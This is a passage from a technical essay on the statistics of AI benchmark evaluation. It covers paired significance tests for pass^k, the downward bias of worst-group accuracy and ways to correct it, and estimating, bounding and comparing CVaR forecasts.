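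McNemar's test does not count partial progress, such as a task that goes from one success in three runs to two. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test does, because it ranks tasks by how much their number of successes changed and then checks whether the gains outweigh the losses.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) applied both McNemar's test and Wilcoxon's to agents on OSWorld, a set of desktop-computer tasks, with three runs per task in each setting. In one experiment, they rewrote the task instructions to make the success criteria explicit. The number of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs rose by a net 22, which was significant under McNemar's test, but its gain in total successes was not significant under Wilcoxon's. For Kimi K2.5, total successes rose significantly, but the net gain of nine tasks solved in all three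 runs was not significant. Pass^3 counts only tasks solved in all three runs, so McNemar's is the appropriate test for a pass^3 ranking.

The same net change is weaker evidence when it results from more gains and losses. In another experiment, the agents followed plans based on their earlier runs. Claude lost a net 15 consistently solved tasks and GPT-5 gained a net 15, but only Claude's change was significant. The formula implies that at most 57 tasks changed status for Claude and at least 59 did for GPT-5.

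Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report 24 comparisons with two tests each. If no setting had any effect, two or three of the 48 results would be significant by chance, so a single significant result is weak evidence. Selecting the best of many leaderboard submissions creates a similar problem.

### The lead on Thinkingbox-Bench

The two leading agents on Li and colleagues' benchmark each have a pass^20 near 47% on 507 tasks. Treating those tasks as a sample from a wider population gives each score a standard error of 2.2 points. The difference between the scores would have a standard error of 3.1 points if the two agents' results were independent. The corrected lead of 2.0 points and the published lead of 0.64 points are both smaller than that.

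A paired test could be more sensitive, but only if the two agents agree on almost every task. A lead of ten perfect records would be significant under McNemar's test only if there were at most 26 tasks on which just one agent had a perfect record. If the two sets of perfect records were unrelated, there would be about 250 such tasks. The actual number can't be calculated from each agent's total, so the totals alone are not enough to determine whether the lead is significant.

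For a claim about these 507 tasks alone, only run noise matters, and it is smaller. The plug-in estimator gives 36% credit to a task with 19 successes in 20 runs, while the unbiased estimator gives it none. GPT-6 Astra's plug-in score is only 1.3 points above its unbiased one, so at most 18 of its tasks can have had exactly 19 successes. This suggests that its run noise is below one point. The same calculation is impossible for Claude Opus 5, whose published score is almost certainly the unbiased one. Claude Opus 5 could keep its lead in a rerun of the same tasks and still lose it on another 507 tasks of the same kind.

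The next table shows how many tasks McNemar's test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the 5% level, when n equals k. The columns give the share of tasks on which only one of the two agents passes all k runs.

| Gap in pass^k | 10% of tasks differ | 20% differ | 50% differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 1,960 | 3,920 | 9,810 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 1,570 |
| 10 points | 76 | 155 | 390 |

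A benchmark of 507 tasks can reliably separate agents that are ten points apart. It can separate agents five points apart only if their records are very similar, and even then it can't reliably detect a two-point gap. Most agent benchmarks are smaller. On the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, even a ten-point gap would usually go undetected.

### The pass threshold

In benchmarks that award partial credit, the evaluator must decide what score counts as a pass. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on office work, professional consultations and other agent tasks, with three runs per task. Each run is scored from 0 to 1, with completing the task weighted 80% and recovering from tool errors 20%. A forbidden action, such as emailing someone the model was not authorised to contact, reduces the score to zero. A run passes if it scores at least 0.75.

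Ye and colleagues used the same runs to recompute the pass^3 ranking at thresholds from 0.60 to 0.90. They compared each ranking with the original using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if every pair of models stays in the same order and −1 if every pair swaps.

| Threshold | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the ranking at 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

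Fourteen models form 91 pairs. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.93 means about three pairs changed order, and 0.74 means about 12 did. Ye and colleagues describe the ranking as stable near the chosen threshold, which is fair for thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80.

Pass^3 is also more sensitive than the average score to how the grader weights the parts of a task. When Ye and colleagues gave completion and error recovery equal weight, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.78 for pass^3 but only to 0.93 for the average. New weights shift every score slightly, and if one run drops from 0.76 to 0.74, it falls below the pass threshold and the task fails pass^3, while the task's average barely changes.

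Many of the swaps probably involve models that the benchmark could not separate at any threshold. On the 199 tasks that all 14 models attempted, the models in third to eighth place had pass^3 scores between 53.8% and 60.3%, each with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Ye and colleagues point out that the average score on general tasks typically varied by only 1.2 points between trials, much less than the gaps between models. That figure doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and it doesn't apply to pass^3.

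### Bayesian estimates

Milletarì and Kundu cite *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2026), which proposes ranking models with a Bayesian analysis. The analysis starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible success probabilities before any runs, and updates it with the results. This gives each success probability a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability if the prior and the statistical model of the runs are right. Unlike the usual standard error, the interval does not shrink to zero when every run passes.

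A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After c successes in n runs, the expected success probability is then (c + 1)/(n + 2). If all agents have the same number of runs per task, averaging this value over tasks gives the same ranking as pass^1, but the Bayesian version also provides intervals.

For pass^k the prior matters much more. After a perfect record in n runs, the uniform prior gives an expected p^k of (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). With n = k = 20, an agent that passed every run of every task would therefore get an estimated pass^20 of only 51%.

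Real results can contradict this uniform prior, which implies that all success counts from 0 to 20 are equally common. For Thinkingbox-Bench's 507 tasks, that would mean about 24 tasks at each count. GPT-6 Astra had 231 tasks with 20 successes, 147 with none, and an average of seven at each count in between, so the prior would greatly underestimate the model's pass^20.

A hierarchical model avoids much of this error by estimating the distribution of success probabilities from all the tasks together. If an agent passes every run or fails every run on nearly all tasks, the fitted distribution reflects this, and a task with a perfect record gets a higher estimated success probability. But the evaluator must assume that the tasks come from a common population and that the chosen family of distributions fits it. The runs must also be independent given each task's success probability, as for the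 ordinary estimator. A leaderboard using such a model would have to publish its prior, since the prior can change both the scores and the ranks.

### What a flawless record proves

An agent with success probability p passes n independent runs in a row with probability p^n. If it passes all n, we can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p for which p^n is below 5%. The resulting lower limit on p is 86% for 20 passes in 20 runs but only 37% for three passes in three runs, so a perfect record on one Claw-Eval task is very weak evidence of the agent's reliability on that task. For large n, the highest failure rate compatible with a perfect record is about 3/n.

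| Success probability to be shown | Flawless runs needed |
|---|---|
| above 50% | 5 |
| above 80% | 14 |
| above 95% | 59 |
| above 99% | 299 |
| above 99.9% | 2,995 |

Showing a 99.9% success rate takes about 3,000 runs if none fail, about 4,700 if one fails, and about 6,300 if two fail. The agent must also be considerably better than 99.9% to be likely to pass. An agent with a true success probability of 99.95% has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure, and at 99.99% the chance is 74%.

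An evaluator can spread the runs over many tasks, but the result then applies only to the average failure rate across them. If an agent passes all 20 runs on each of 150 tasks, that average is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. Any one task could still have a failure rate of 14%, because this would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the average.

The evaluator must also choose the tasks before seeing the results. GPT-6 Astra's 231 perfect records on Thinkingbox-Bench add up to 4,620 runs without a failure, but they don't show that it is 99.9% reliable on those tasks, because the tasks were selected for having no failures. The 231 may include tasks that it sometimes fails but passed every time by luck, and they exclude similar tasks on which it happened to fail.

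Time horizons also require more data when the standard is stricter. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter. For tasks of a single length, five flawless runs would be enough to show a success rate above 50%, but showing a rate above 80% would take 14.

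METR instead fits a curve of success rate against task length, so results at every length contribute to both horizons. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The distance from there to the 80% horizon depends on how steeply the curve falls, so an error in the estimated slope shifts the 80% horizon even when the 50% horizon is correct. Neither horizon is a form of pass^k, because neither shows whether the failures at a given length are scattered or concentrated in particular tasks.

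## Computing worst-group accuracy and sizing the groups

Unlike pass^k, worst-group accuracy needs only one answer per test example, so it also suits classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input. However, the evaluator must know which group each example belongs to, and each group needs enough examples for a reliable score.

The evaluator chooses one or more attributes, such as the language of a text, and groups the test examples by the values of those attributes. If a system gets c of the n examples in a group right, the group's accuracy is c/n. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest group accuracy. It does not weight groups by size, so a group of 500 examples can determine the score as easily as a group of 14,000.

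### How WILDS forms its groups

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of ten datasets for testing how well models perform when test data differ from training data. One of them, CivilComments, contains 448,000 comments on online articles, which a classifier must label as toxic or not. Crowdworkers determined each comment's toxicity by majority vote and marked which identities it mentions, so the groups depend on whom a comment is about rather than who wrote it.

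Koh and colleagues use eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. They split the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic, which gives 16 groups. The groups overlap because a comment about a Black Christian counts under both identities. Comments that mention none of the eight identities aren't in any group.

The split by toxicity matters because most comments are harmless. On the test set, a classifier that never flagged anything would correctly classify 68% of the comments that mention Black people, its lowest accuracy on any of the eight identities. With the split, its worst-group accuracy is zero. Koh and colleagues also split by toxicity to catch a classifier that is equally accurate on two identities but wrongly flags harmless comments about one and misses toxic comments about the other. Their standard model had an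 average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%.

Three of their decisions served only to make the groups larger. They tripled the size of the original test set, to 133,782 comments. They merged five identities, including transgender and bisexual, into the LGBTQ group, and another five, including Jewish, Hindu and atheist, into "other religions". They also dropped the psychiatric or mental illness group, which had too few comments for an accurate estimate. Its measured accuracies seemed higher than those of the other groups, so it probably would not have determined the worst-group accuracy.

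The smallest remaining group is the 520 toxic comments that mention other religions. An accuracy of 72% on this group has a standard error of about 2.0 points. With the original test set, the standard error would have been about 3.4 points.

Merging can hide failures. If a tenth of those 520 comments were about Hindus and a classifier misclassified all of them, the accuracy of the merged group would fall by only about seven points.

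Four of the ten WILDS datasets use a tail metric as a main score, and in two of those four that metric is something other than worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups | Tail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | whether a comment is toxic | 8 identities, split by toxicity | lowest accuracy |
| FMoW | land use in a satellite image | 5 world regions | lowest accuracy |
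| PovertyMap | household wealth from a satellite image | urban and rural areas | lower of two correlations |
| Amazon | star rating from the text of a review | 1,334 reviewers | accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers |

The Amazon test set has 75 reviews per reviewer, which is too few to measure the lowest per-reviewer accuracy reliably. Even if the model's true accuracy were 71.9% (its actual average) for every reviewer, the lowest of the 1,334 measured accuracies would be around 54%. The 10th percentile is less sensitive to chance than the minimum. Koh and colleagues calculate that chance alone would put it at 65.4%, but the model's measured value was 53.8%, so most of the shortfall from the average reflects real differences between reviewers.

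### Why the measured minimum is too low

Suppose a system's true accuracy is 80% in every group. Each group's measured accuracy is partly luck, and taking the minimum selects the unluckiest group. With 100 examples per group, each measurement has a standard error of four points. On average, the lowest of four measurements is about one standard error below the true accuracy, and the lowest of 16 is about 1.8 standard errors below it.

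The table gives the expected worst-group score for this system, whose true worst-group accuracy is 80% in every cell.

| Examples per group | 4 groups | 16 groups | 64 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75.8% | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| 400 | 77.9% | 76.4% | 75.2% |
| 1,600 | 79.0% | 78.2% | 77.6% |

Worst-group scores are therefore not comparable between benchmarks whose groups differ in number or size. Dividing a test set into more groups also makes each group smaller, and both changes lower the score. On a test set of 6,400 examples, the same system would score 79.0% with four groups, 76.4% with 16 and 70.2% with 64.

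When all m groups have n examples and the same true accuracy p, the downward bias is approximately

c(m) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where c is 1.03 for four groups, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. The bias is smaller when accuracies really differ, and it nearly disappears when one group is far below the rest, because the minimum then picks that group whatever the noise. In FMoW, the standard model scored 32.3% on images from Africa and at least 55% in every other region, so its worst-region score has almost no such bias.

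Because the bias differs between systems, it can also distort their ranking within a single benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 16 groups of 100 examples. One system has a true accuracy of 80% in every group, while another has 84% in 15 groups and 74% in the last. Their true worst-group accuracies are six points apart, yet their measured worst-group accuracies would both average about 73%. Any of the first system's 16 groups can score low by chance, while the second system's lowest score usually comes from its one weak group.

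### More groups in Stylized Meta-Album

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, built 12 image datasets in which the number of groups can vary widely. They redrew photographs in 20 visual styles, such as "autumn leaves" or "cloud". Each dataset has 20 subject classes, and each pairing of a class with a style is a group, so there are 400 groups. Their experiments used K classes and K styles, with K between 2 and 12, which gives K² groups. In the training data, each class appeared mostly in one style, so a model could learn to recognise the style instead of the subject.

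As K grew, worst-group accuracy on the aircraft and texture datasets fell to nearly zero for many training methods, although accuracy over all groups stayed relatively high. To explain the fall, Mussard and colleagues treat the group accuracies as independent draws from one distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and give the expected minimum as

μ − σ√(2 log K²)

They present this as exact, but it is an approximation for very large numbers of groups and overstates the fall when there are few. For four groups, it puts the minimum 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, but the correct figure for a normal distribution is 1.03.

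The σ in this formula also combines measurement noise with real differences between groups, and only the drop in score caused by noise is bias. A benchmark with more groups is more likely to include one that is truly difficult, in which case its worst-group score should be lower.

The noise was large in the texture dataset. Each group has 120 images, and 24 of them (20%) were used for validation, when a developer chooses between versions of a model. If a model's true accuracy were 50% in all 64 groups at K = 8, its worst-group validation accuracy would still be about 26% on average. A developer who chose the version with the highest worst-group validation accuracy would be choosing largely by luck.

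Mussard and colleagues therefore propose choosing by top-3 worst-group accuracy, the average accuracy of the three worst groups. They tested this with a training method that uses equally many examples from every group. For each dataset, they made ten random selections of classes and styles, tuned the method by each of three validation scores, and trained five models with the chosen settings. The table gives worst-group test accuracy with 64 groups.

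| Dataset | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by worst three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 19.8% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Birds | 85.3% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Dogs | 31.2% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Plants | 64.3% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Satellite images | 56.9% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Textures | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.6% |

Choosing by the worst three groups gave the best result on five of the six datasets, but its gains over choosing by the single worst group exceeded twice their standard errors only on birds and plants. With 16 groups, choosing by the worst three beat choosing by the worst one on three datasets and lost on three. With 64 groups, even choosing by average accuracy gave better results than choosing by the worst group on four of the six datasets.

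These results support using the top-3 score to choose between versions of a model. Mussard and colleagues still judged the final models by worst-group accuracy, so they did not test top-3 as a score for ranking systems.

### Reducing the bias, and what it costs

The most direct way to reduce the bias is to enlarge the groups, but this also requires the most data. Keeping the bias below one percentage point at a true accuracy of 80% takes about 1,700 examples per group with four groups, 5,000 with 16, and 8,800 with 64, or more than 560,000 in total for 64 groups. Merging groups reduces the number of examples needed but can hide failures.

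Averaging the worst few groups, a form of conditional value-at-risk, reduces the bias without new data. With 16 groups of 100 examples and a true accuracy of 80% in every group, the average of the worst three is about 5.5 points too low, compared with 7.3 for the minimum. But the average is less sensitive to a single very poor result. A system that scores zero in one group and 80% in the others has a worst-three average of 53%.

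The bias is hard to correct because its size depends on the true accuracies, which are unknown. Adding back the bias calculated for equally accurate groups would be badly wrong for FMoW, where accuracy really is far lower for Africa than for the other regions.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, solve a related problem for which an exact correction exists. They show that common measures of the differences between groups, such as the gap between the best and the worst, are too high on average. For the variance across K groups, the expected excess is the average squared standard error of the group accuracies:

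expected measured variance = true variance + (σ₁² + … + σ_K²)/K

Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. In one of their simulations, 5,000 people form 100 groups of 50, and the model is 80% accurate in every group. Sampling noise alone would give the measured accuracies a standard deviation of about 5.7 points.

The correction adjusts the variance but not the minimum. An evaluator can also use it for shrinkage, which moves each group's measured accuracy towards the overall average, and moves it further when the measurement is noisier. Suppose the measured accuracies have a standard deviation of five points and each has a standard error of four. Variances add, so the true accuracies have a variance of about 25 − 16 = 9, or a standard deviation of about three points. If the average is 80%, a group measured at 70% keeps 9/25 of its ten-point deficit, so its estimated accuracy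 is 76.4%.

Shrinkage assumes that the groups' true accuracies come from a common distribution, usually a bell curve. If one small group has a severe problem and the others have none, shrinkage discards much of the evidence of that problem. The lowest shrunken estimate is also higher, on average, than the lowest true accuracy, because the group with the lowest estimate is not always the group with the lowest true accuracy.

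Regression can use information that separate group averages leave out. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) compares people with three language models in several languages. Its regression includes a term for the difficulty of each test item, so a language doesn't look weak merely because of a few hard items. The paper also adjusts its comparisons between languages for the number of pairs, which reduces the risk that a language looks weakest only by chance. The drawback is that other people must be able to check and reproduce the statistical model.

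### Intervals for a minimum

An ordinary confidence interval for the worst group doesn't account for the evaluator having picked that group because its score was low. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of groups. With 16 groups, each interval needs 99.7% confidence to give at least 95% confidence that all 16 contain their group's true accuracy. If a model gets 73 of 100 examples right in the lowest-scoring of 16 groups, the ordinary interval runs from about 64% to 81%, and the corrected one from about 60% to 85%. The correction remains valid when groups overlap, as they do in CivilComments.

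The bootstrap, which recomputes a score on random resamples of the test data, fails for worst-group accuracy unless the evaluator corrects it. Resampling adds to the noise already in the data, which pushes the minimum further below the true value. With 16 groups of 100 examples and a true accuracy of 80% in every group, the measured minimum averages about 73%, and the minima of the resamples centre on roughly 70%.

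Lum and colleagues measured how often 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance across groups. When all groups had the same true accuracy, neither the uncorrected intervals nor those computed after subtracting the noise only once ever contained it. Intervals computed after subtracting both layers of noise contained it at least 93% of the time in all four simulated scenarios.

They then applied the method to a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The smallest of the eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. Uncorrected intervals indicated definite differences between racial groups and between age groups in how often the model recognised high earners. After the double correction, the intervals included zero, so the data were compatible with no difference.

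An evaluator can also pick the worst group on one half of the test data and measure its accuracy on the other half. This gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen group's accuracy, but the standard error is about 40% larger than with all the data, and the chosen group may not be the one with the lowest true accuracy.

### Which groups to use

Statistical corrections can't reveal a failure that the groups don't capture. FMoW's standard model, trained on images from before 2013, scored 69.1% in Africa on other images from the same period, better than in Asia, Europe or the Americas. Its accuracy in Africa dropped to 32.3% only on images from 2016 onwards, so an evaluator who grouped the older images by region would have missed the drop.

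Failures can also be concentrated in intersections that nobody defined as groups. Suppose a classifier is right on 97% of comments about Christian men and Muslim women, but on only 63% of comments about Christian women and Muslim men. If the four sets are equally large, accuracy is 80% for each of the groups men, women, Christians and Muslims.

Testing every intersection soon requires more data than is available. The eight identities in CivilComments can combine in 256 ways, or 512 when split by toxicity, and many combinations are rare. Koh and colleagues state that the dataset is too small to estimate accuracy on intersections reliably. They suggest generating extra comments from templates. This supplies enough examples, but template sentences may not resemble what people write.

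Another approach is to find groups from the model's behaviour. Uzunoğlu and colleagues cluster questions for which a model assigns similar probabilities to the possible answers, using between two and 20 clusters. This can reveal weaknesses that no one thought to label. But each model then gets its own groups, so a leaderboard could not compare worst-group accuracies across models, and developers of closed models may not disclose the probabilities. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried clustering questions by their text, which gives every model the same groups, and found similar results about which benchmarks have uneven performance. A leaderboard could use text-based clusters, provided its organisers publish them before anyone submits a system.

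When a dataset has several attributes, the evaluator must also decide whether to take one minimum over everything. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, take a separate minimum for each attribute. They work with tables of data, such as bank and census records, in which each attribute has two values and each record one of two labels. Every attribute therefore defines four groups. Their worst-group score is the lowest of the four accuracies, averaged over attributes:

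score = (1/A) × sum over attributes of the lowest accuracy among the attribute's four groups

where A is the number of attributes. The pretrained model TabPFN averaged 73.8% over groups and 47.9% on this score, across five datasets.

Averaging the minima makes the score less noisy and less biased than taking a single minimum over all groups. With eight attributes, 32 groups of 100 examples and a true accuracy of 80% in every group, the average would be about 76% and the single minimum about 71%. But averaging also lets a strength on one attribute offset a weakness on another. A system that gets every example wrong in one group, and whose worst group on each of the other seven attributes scores 80%, still gets 70%. The two versions measure different things, but Kim and colleagues call theirs worst-group accuracy, the name others use for the single minimum.

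### Worst-language scores

Languages are often the most natural groups for language models. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) reports results on a translated version of MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The models scored 66% to 69% in English but 31% to 48% in Hindi. English accuracy barely separates the models, even though the weakest in Hindi scored only about six points above the 25% expected from guessing.

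Scoring models by their worst language can also reverse their ranking. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested two small open-weight models on claims in four languages.

| Model | English | German | Greek | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0% | 70.5% | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 63.7% | 46.8% | 34.2% |

Llama leads by 22 points in English, but Qwen leads by 16 in Romanian, the worst language for both models. All eight percentages are multiples of 1/190, which suggests 190 claims per language. The standard errors for Romanian would then be about three points, so Qwen's lead there is too large to be noise.

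The meaning of the gap is less clear because the correct answer to nearly every claim was "refuted". A model that always gave this answer would score very well in every language, and one that too rarely gave it in Romanian would score badly there, however well it could assess the evidence. Splitting each language by the correct answer, as CivilComments does with toxicity, would expose a model that always answers "refuted", but the few claims with other answers would form very small groups.

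*Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (2025) measures unevenness by the standard deviation across six languages, averaged over tasks. A Mistral model was the least consistent by this measure, at 0.204, and failed the tutoring task completely in Czech and Telugu. A standard deviation shows that results vary, but not how bad the worst one is. Lum and colleagues' argument that noise inflates such measures, most of all when the groups are small, also applies to it.

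Some of that study's material was translated and then checked rather than written in the target language, so it may read less naturally. A low score in one language can therefore reflect the quality of the test as well as the model's ability. CivilComments has a similar problem, since Koh and colleagues note that annotators may disagree more often about comments on some identities. An evaluator should check the worst group's labels before attributing its low score to the model.

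## Conditional value-at-risk: averaging the worst outcomes

Mussard and colleagues' top-3 score is a conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) in which the outcomes are groups. With 64 groups, the worst three make up about 5%. An evaluator who has a number for how bad each outcome was can average the worst runs, tasks or prompts in the same way.

### From a threshold to an average

Suppose an agent handles 20 refunds. Eighteen cost the shop nothing, one mistake costs 40 dollars and another costs 400. The mean loss is 22 dollars.

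Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss at which the worst share α of outcomes begins. With α at 10%, the worst share consists of the two mistakes, so VaR is 40 dollars. CVaR is the average loss within that share, or 220 dollars. VaR doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are. If the larger mistake had cost only 40 dollars, VaR would still be 40, but CVaR would fall to 40 and the mean to 4. Any number from 0 to 40 separates the two mistakes from the other runs and could serve as VaR, but the choice doesn't affect CVaR. Finance papers usually give the confidence level instead of the tail share, so their 95% CVaR is the average over the worst 5%.

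VaR can also make a combination of risks look worse than the sum of its parts. Suppose two agents work independently, and each has a 4% chance of losing 100 dollars. At α = 5%, each has a VaR of zero because it loses money less than 5% of the time. But the chance that at least one of them loses money is 7.8%, so the pair has a VaR of 100 dollars. The CVaR is 80 dollars for each agent and 103 dollars for the pair. The CVaR of a combination never exceeds the sum of the separate CVaRs. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) describes CVaR as a "coherent" risk measure, and this property is one of the conditions for coherence.

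CVaR also has a convenient formula, which goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev's earlier paper, *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000). For a loss X,

CVaR = minimum over v of [ v + E[max(X − v, 0)] / α ]

Here v is a trial threshold, and the second term is the average excess above it, divided by α. In the refund example, with v = 40, one run exceeds the threshold by 360 dollars. Averaged over all 20 runs, the excess is 18 dollars, which gives 40 + 18/0.1 = 220. A threshold of 100 gives 250, and no threshold gives less than 220. The minimum occurs at the VaR, so one calculation produces both VaR and CVaR.

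The cutoff for the worst share often falls within a group of tied outcomes. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, give an example in which a run scores 0 with probability 4%, 0.5 with probability 8%, and 1 otherwise. The worst 10% includes all the zeros but only three-quarters of the runs that score 0.5, so its average is 0.3. A common shorthand defines CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or beyond the threshold, which would include 12% of runs and give 0.33. The error can be much larger for pass/fail results. If a system passes 95% of its runs, the threshold for the worst 10% is a pass, so the shorthand averages every run and gives 95% instead of the correct 50%.

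### When CVaR only rescales the average

In both versions of the refund example, CVaR is exactly ten times the mean loss. Bourigault and colleagues prove that CVaR equals the mean loss divided by α whenever the share of runs with any loss is below α. The same is true when that share equals α, as it does here. In either case, the worst α share of runs contains every loss, and any other runs in it have no loss. If every system on a leaderboard meets this condition, ranking by CVaR gives the same order as ranking by the mean.

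CVaR adds information when some systems have losses more often than α. These three agents have the same mean loss:

| Losses in 20 runs | Mean | 10% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of nothing, one of 40 dollars, one of 400 | 22 | 220 |
| ten of 4 dollars, ten of 40 | 22 | 40 |
| 20 of 22 dollars | 22 | 22 |

For pass/fail results, a failure counts as a loss of 1 and a pass as 0. If the failure rate is f, CVaR equals f/α, up to a maximum of 1. At α = 10%, failure rates of 3% and 6% become 30% and 60%, and any failure rate of 10% or more becomes 100%. Claude Opus 5 has the highest average on Thinkingbox-Bench but fails a third of its runs, so its 10% CVaR over runs would be 100%, as would every other model's. A larger α would separate the models, but only in the order of their failure rates.

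Graded losses avoid this problem. Bourigault and colleagues study workflows in which a language model repeatedly reviews an answer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the score depends on the model's stated confidence as well as its answer, so a confident mistake lowers the score more than a hesitant one. On FinQA, whose answers are figures based on financial reports, the score falls as the relative error grows.

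Even with graded losses, CVaR and the mean can lead to the same priorities. Bourigault and colleagues calculated which steps of each workflow contribute most to uncertainty about the 10% CVaR and which contribute most to uncertainty about the mean. For the typical FinQA question, the priorities were identical, as they must be when runs with any loss are rarer than α. They differed on MMLU-Pro, where failures were more frequent.

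An evaluator with only pass/fail results can instead compute CVaR over tasks, using each task's success rate. But sorting tasks by measured success makes the tail look worse than it is, as it did for agent A, which has an 80% chance of success on every task. On a large benchmark, A would appear to score about 47% on its worst tenth of tasks with five runs per task, 63% with 20 and 73% with 100. Before concluding that an agent has a weak tail, the evaluator should calculate how low its score on the worst tenth would be by chance alone, as Koh and colleagues did for Amazon reviewers.

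### The number of observations in the tail

A CVaR estimate from n outcomes averages the worst α × n of them, approximately. At α = 5%, that is about 25 tasks in a benchmark of 507, or one run in a set of 20.

The refund example shows how unstable the result can be. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of a 400-dollar mistake and a 5% chance of a 40-dollar mistake. In 36% of repetitions of the 20-run test, no 400-dollar mistake would occur, and the measured CVaR would be 40 dollars or less. In another 26%, at least two 400-dollar mistakes would occur, and the measured CVaR would be 400 dollars.

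A concentration bound limits how far an estimate can stray from the true value. If losses lie between 0 and U and runs are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured CVaR exceeds the true CVaR by no more than

(U/α) × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The proof uses the true VaR as the threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. The measured CVaR is the formula's minimum over all thresholds, so it can't exceed the value at the true VaR. That value is an average of n independent terms, each with expectation equal to the true CVaR and a range of at most U/α. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of such averages, then gives the result.

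The same inequality for an ordinary mean lacks the factor 1/α. With 1,000 runs and δ = 5%, the bound is 3.9% of U for the mean but 77% for the 5% CVaR. Reducing the CVaR bound to 10% of U takes about 60,000 runs. These bounds hold for any distribution of losses in the range, so typical errors are smaller.

Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved bounds on both overestimates and underestimates. Evaluators usually worry more about underestimating the tail loss, and Brown's bound on that error grows only with 1/√α. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, found bounds that are often significantly tighter. All of these bounds require a known limit on losses. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) also covers unbounded losses, but only if extreme losses become rare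 quickly enough. Evaluators measuring financial damage may have no evidence for that assumption.

Evaluators can sometimes get more information from the same budget by restarting a workflow at an intermediate step. Bourigault and colleagues use a short pilot to estimate which steps most affect the tail, then sample those steps more often. In CliffWalking, a simple simulated navigation task, this reduced the mean squared error of the CVaR estimate by 76% compared with complete runs on the same budget. However, the pilot can miss a rare but important outcome. On MMLU-Pro, the basic method did worse than sampling every step equally for two of the six models. A version that also favours frequently visited steps corrected this.

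### Comparing forecasts of CVaR

Suppose two developers each forecast the CVaR of the same agent before deployment, and the operator later wants to know whose forecast was better. The operator could compare forecasts of the mean by their squared error, because the true mean has the lowest expected squared error. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, call a statistic elicitable if some scoring rule similarly gives the correct forecast the best expected score.

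CVaR alone is not elicitable, meaning that no scoring rule always gives the true CVaR the best expected score. Suppose agent C always loses 100 dollars, while agent D loses 200 dollars in 5% of runs and nothing otherwise. Both have a 10% CVaR of 100 dollars. If such a scoring rule existed, 100 dollars would be the best forecast for each agent. It would also be the best forecast for a service that sends half its customers to each, because the service's expected score is the average of the two agents' expected scores. But the service's worst 10% of runs consist of 200-dollar losses in 2.5% of all runs and 100-dollar losses in 7.5%, so its CVaR is 125 dollars.

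Fissler and Ziegel show that, under mild conditions, VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula suggests why. When v is the correct VaR, CVaR is the expected value of v + max(X − v, 0)/α, and a scoring rule can reward correct forecasts of an expected value. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) concludes that only joint forecasts of the two are comparable, so anyone ranking CVaR forecasts should ask for VaR forecasts as well. This doesn't affect a leaderboard whose organizers run the systems themselves and calculate CVaR from the results.

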